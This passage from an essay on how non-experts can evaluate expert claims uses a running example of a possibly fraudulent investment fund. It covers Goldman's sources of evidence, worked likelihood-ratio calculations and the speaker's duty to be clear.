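### 3. Ask for something that fits the type of claim

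A speaker who understands a claim can usually connect it to something the listener already understands. What to ask for depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | What to ask for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A simple example of the objects it describes | No example, even for other mathematicians |
| A physical theory | A measurement it predicts | Any result would fit |
| A moral view | A case where it disagrees with a rival view | It always supports what the speaker already wanted |
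| A medical treatment | How many patients recover with it and without it | Only stories about patients who recovered |
| An investment | Who pays the profits, and why | The name of the method again |

Most people wouldn't understand the theorem "every group of prime order is cyclic", but a mathematician could explain it with a clock that has seven hours. If the hand starts at 7 and moves three hours at a time, it lands on 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 7, which is every hour. On a six-hour clock, a hand that starts at 6 and moves two hours at a time reaches only 2, 4 and 6. The relevant difference is that seven is a prime number and six isn't. The listener still doesn't know why the theorem is true, but can see roughly what it means and how it might have been false.

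A physicist can help even without giving a number, by naming the quantity the theory predicts, such as how much the Sun bends starlight. For a moral view, it is fairer to start with a case that should be easy to decide under that view, because borderline cases are hard under every moral view.

People often apply the test for one type of claim to another, for example by demanding an experiment from a mathematician. They may also conclude too much from the result. An expert may give a bad answer only because they are poor at thinking of examples. A good answer shows only that the claim means something, since frauds who invent data can usually say exactly what the data would show.

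Maria asks who pays the fund's profits. Her friend says that pension funds do, because they want protection against a crash. This answer is sensible and matches what she worked out herself.

### 4. Ask a follow-up question

Bluffers can prepare for the obvious question more easily than for the follow-up. Maria asks what happened in the fund's worst month, then why the loss wasn't larger. Cruz and Lombrozo found that follow-up questions also make listeners less satisfied with empty jargon.

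A useful answer might be: "We lost 9% in March 2020. Since then we've spent part of the premiums on insurance of our own, which lowers our return in normal months." It contains a date, a drawback and a figure she can check. A worse answer would be: "Our convexity engine dynamically neutralises tail exposure." This gives her more terms to look up and doesn't mention any month.

An outsider may not recognise a good answer, which is why the Imitation Game works best with insiders as judges. She can borrow a question from someone in the field, or ask for facts she can check without expertise. She could also make the opposite error and mistake hesitation for bluffing, since an honest manager may need to look up the worst month while a practised salesman answers at once.

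Sometimes the answer replaces the original claim with a weaker one. In the LessWrong essay *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly* (TurnTrout, 2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner criticises people who defend a false statement by saying the author was being sloppy and meant something else. A dishonest author can always use this excuse, because nobody can check what he meant.

Some corrections are harmless, though. One commenter imagined Bob trying to prove that BIC makes blue pens by saying he has some in his desk drawer. The pens turn out to be on the kitchen table, but they still prove his point. A correction is harmless if the corrected claim still supports the same conclusion. If Maria's friend says that "minimal drawdown" meant "minimal compared with shares", the corrected claim no longer supports the original conclusion. Shares have sometimes lost half their value, so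 a fund could do much better than that and still lose a fifth of her money.

### 5. Look outside the text

Maria cannot find out whether the fund's money exists by asking about the method. She needs evidence from someone other than the seller. In an influential paper, *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence that novices can use to choose between disagreeing experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

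**Arguments.** Novices usually can't judge an expert's premises or how well those premises support the conclusion, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Levy is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters. A written exchange is probably safer than a live one, because both sides have time to reply and readers can look for unanswered objections.

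**Agreement.** More experts on one side make a claim more credible only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios, here with the chance of agreement when a claim is true divided by the chance when it is false:

combined ratio = first expert's ratio × second expert's ratio, given what the first one said

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the first expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4. The table shows what happens when a second expert agrees.

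| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees with the first if it is false | Combined ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| A follower who always copies | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

A thousand followers who always copy would still leave the chance at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says. A follower who copies only 40% of the time would also leave it at 80%, if he is equally likely to copy true and false claims. Another expert's agreement adds evidence if he ran his own experiment, or if he examined the first expert's reasons and would have objected to bad ones.

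Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may not hold when a follower chose the leader carefully. If a doctor tried several colleagues and now always defers to one of them, her latest agreement adds no evidence, but her choice is evidence that the colleague is good.

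Levy's more practical objection is that scientists constantly rely on each other, with good reason, so an outsider can't easily tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

**Assessments by others.** Degrees, professional licences and prizes show that other experts have judged someone competent. Levy replies that in lasting disputes both sides have impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of campaigners who spread doubt about established science. A novice also has to decide which assessors to trust, which raises the original problem again. In finance, a licence is worth checking but proves little, as Madoff's career showed.

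**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't show which group was right, since companies may pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. But a reader learns little from a favourable company-funded report, because such reports rarely reach unfavourable conclusions.

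An outsider can often discover people's interests easily, but comparing them is harder. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse scientists of chasing grants, just as scientists accuse sceptics of taking industry money, and he thinks a novice who doubts both sides can't settle this alone. He doesn't claim that the two sides are equally compromised. Maria's case is simpler because she only has to ask whether her friend earns a commission.

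**Track records.** Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, as must a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Novices can also give some credit to the people such experts train.

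A successful prediction is more impressive when there were many ways for it to be wrong. If 1,000 fund managers guess by coin toss whether shares will rise each year, about 31 will be right five years in a row. Levy adds that some successes are hard to interpret. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

Levy accepts that all these criteria are relevant. His main objection is that people can only use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts good universities will trust the experts those universities employ, but someone who trusts a bad news channel will trust the experts it invites and be misled, however conscientiously they check credentials. Levy therefore puts more hope in making reliable sources easier to recognise than in advising novices.

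Other philosophers are more hopeful. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports Elizabeth Anderson's argument that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can judge whom to believe about climate change, for instance by finding out who evades peer review. It also discusses evidence collected by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that people already use cues much like Goldman's, such as past performance and the majority's opinion. But their judgment lapses in systematic ways. Mercier argues that people who are too tired to think carefully become more stubborn, not more gullible, so they may be especially likely to reject an honest expert.

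Levy is probably right that if an easy check could settle a long public dispute, it usually would have done so already. But a private offer hasn't been through years of argument, and one phone call might expose it. Maria still has to trust someone, such as a bank or a regulator, but she can choose one the fund didn't recommend.

She asks which bank holds the fund's assets and whether the bank can confirm this to her directly. She plans to look up the bank's number herself, in case the one in the brochure is fake. Her friend says the arrangements are confidential and nobody outside the firm can check them.

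### 6. Rely, wait or decline

Maria doesn't have to decide whether the fund is honest. She can rely on the claim, wait for more evidence, or decline to act on it. She can also rely on it only partly, for example by investing an amount she could afford to lose.

Waiting makes sense when better evidence is coming and the delay would do little harm. A reader can wait for specialists to check a proof, but a patient with a fast-growing tumour may have to choose a doctor and rely on her. If a seller sets a deadline, the buyer has reason to ask what would change after it passes.

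You can turn down a claim without concluding that it is fraudulent. "I don't understand this well enough to invest" is a sufficient reason, and it accuses nobody. People often wrongly feel that they have to refute a claim, however vague, before they can turn it down. Others make the mistake of treating their own refusal as proof that the speaker was lying.

### The investment in numbers

Suppose 2% of offers like this one are fraudulent. Suppose also that a dense style has a likelihood ratio of 1.47, as the obfuscation index did in Markowitz's study of scientific papers, and that refusing independent verification has a ratio of 10.

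| What Maria knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds of fraud | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is an offer of this kind | – | 1 to 49 | 2% (assumed) |
| The brochure is dense | 1.47 (borrowed from papers) | 1.47 to 49 | 2.9% |
| The fund also refuses verification | 10 (assumed) | 14.7 to 49 | 23% |

The 2% starting chance and the ratio of 10 are assumptions, and the 1.47 may be quite wrong for brochures. A ratio of 10 would be right if, for example, half of fraudulent funds and 5% of honest ones refused verification. If the true ratio were 3, the final chance of fraud would be only about 8%.

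Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the two signs are independent, meaning that a fund with a dense brochure is no more likely to refuse verification than an equally honest fund with a plain one. This may be false, since a secretive firm might both write densely and refuse verification. If the style adds no information once Maria knows about the refusal, the chance is 17%. In either case, the refusal matters much more than the style.

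If the fund had agreed to verification, the chance of fraud would have fallen from 2.9% to about 1.6% under the same assumptions. Confirmation from the bank should lower it further, because a fraudulent fund may agree to a check and then keep postponing it.

Whether 23% is too high depends on what she could gain or lose. Suppose an ordinary investment would earn her $600 in a year, and this fund, if honest, would earn $1,200. She gains $600 by choosing an honest fund over the ordinary investment. If it is a fraud, she loses her $10,000 and the $600 she would otherwise have earned. Ignoring other risks, she should decline when

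chance of fraud > gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 600 ÷ (600 + 10,600), or about 5.4%

The dense brochure alone leaves the chance of fraud below this threshold, so it isn't a good enough reason to decline. The refusal raises that chance well above the threshold, so she should turn the fund down even though, on these figures, there is a 77% chance that it is honest.

### The cost of being wrong

A reader who is too suspicious misses what honest but unclear people know, and this harms some groups more than others. Suppose a reader rejects every paper that seems dense, and that this includes 70% of honest papers by people writing in a second language but only 40% of other honest papers. The second-language writers would lose far more of their honest work. Markowitz and Hancock called their own model "not feasible" for detecting fraudulent science, and singled out its false alarms as a problem. An editor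 who strongly dislikes clumsy English has no such published error rate to check his own judgment against.

New fields have a similar problem because they may have no textbook or agreed vocabulary, and their experts haven't had time to build a track record. Most of Goldman's sources of evidence therefore favour established fields, whether or not the new idea is right.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had almost no formal training when he sent pages of formulas, without proofs, to three professors in England. Two didn't respond. The third, G. H. Hardy, wrote that some of the formulas "defeated me completely", but he could see that only a first-rate mathematician could have produced them. He brought Ramanujan to England, where they worked together for years. Larson doesn't blame the other two professors, because they had good reason to expect more from their own research. Hardy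 could recognise the quality of the formulas because he knew the subject. A novice with such a letter would do better to pass it to a specialist than to judge it.

Trusting an answer because it is fluent can be just as harmful. If Maria's friend had described a "convexity engine" warmly and without hesitation, Maria might have stopped asking questions and lost $10,000. She would eventually find out about the lost money, but someone who ignores an honest expert may never learn what they missed. People may therefore become more suspicious with experience even when they were already suspicious enough.

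### Who owes whom clarity

It seems unfair to leave all the work to the listener when the speaker could have been clearer. TurnTrout compares an unclear author to someone whose confusing directions to the library send you to the post office, and who then says that he knew the way and you misunderstood him. Readers should make a good-faith effort, but an author who has misled them should admit it and clarify. TurnTrout speaks from experience. During his PhD, he spent thousands of hours proving theorems about AI agents that he now considers misguided, because he was confused about how such agents work.

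Clear writing also saves time overall. If an unclear article takes each of 1,000 readers ten extra minutes, together they lose about 167 hours, far more than the extra day the author could have spent making it clear. Larson makes the same case for journals, and wants referees in every field to insist on defined terms and identifiable claims, as they do in mathematics.

*No you need to write clearer*, an essay about research on AI safety, argues that writers in new fields have an even stronger duty to be clear, because they can't send a confused newcomer to a textbook as a biologist can. Without shared assumptions to rely on, they have to be much more explicit.

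The main reply is that experts have limited time. A scientist who receives 200 questions a week and spends 15 minutes on each would spend 50 hours a week answering them, before doing any science. Commenters on *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly* added that nobody can make every detail precise or foresee every misreading. Specialists also write for each other, and Scientific American's *Defensive Scholarly Writing and Science Communication* describes how the habits that make a paper precise for colleagues conflict with how the public reads about science.

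Some knowledge is also hard to put into a short argument. One commenter described experts whose opinion comes from years of reading and experience, none of it decisive by itself. If listeners insist on a proper argument, such an expert may make one up on the spot, and it will often be subtly wrong because it isn't why he holds the opinion. A listener who refutes it has learned little about whether the opinion is true. The listener may learn more by asking how often the expert's hunches have been right.

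The duty to be clear probably depends on whom the speaker is addressing and what he wants from them. A mathematician writing for other mathematicians has little duty to be clear to laymen, but a fund manager who asks the public for money can't reasonably complain that they don't know his vocabulary. Even if he has no time to explain option pricing to every customer, he could let the bank confirm that the money is there.
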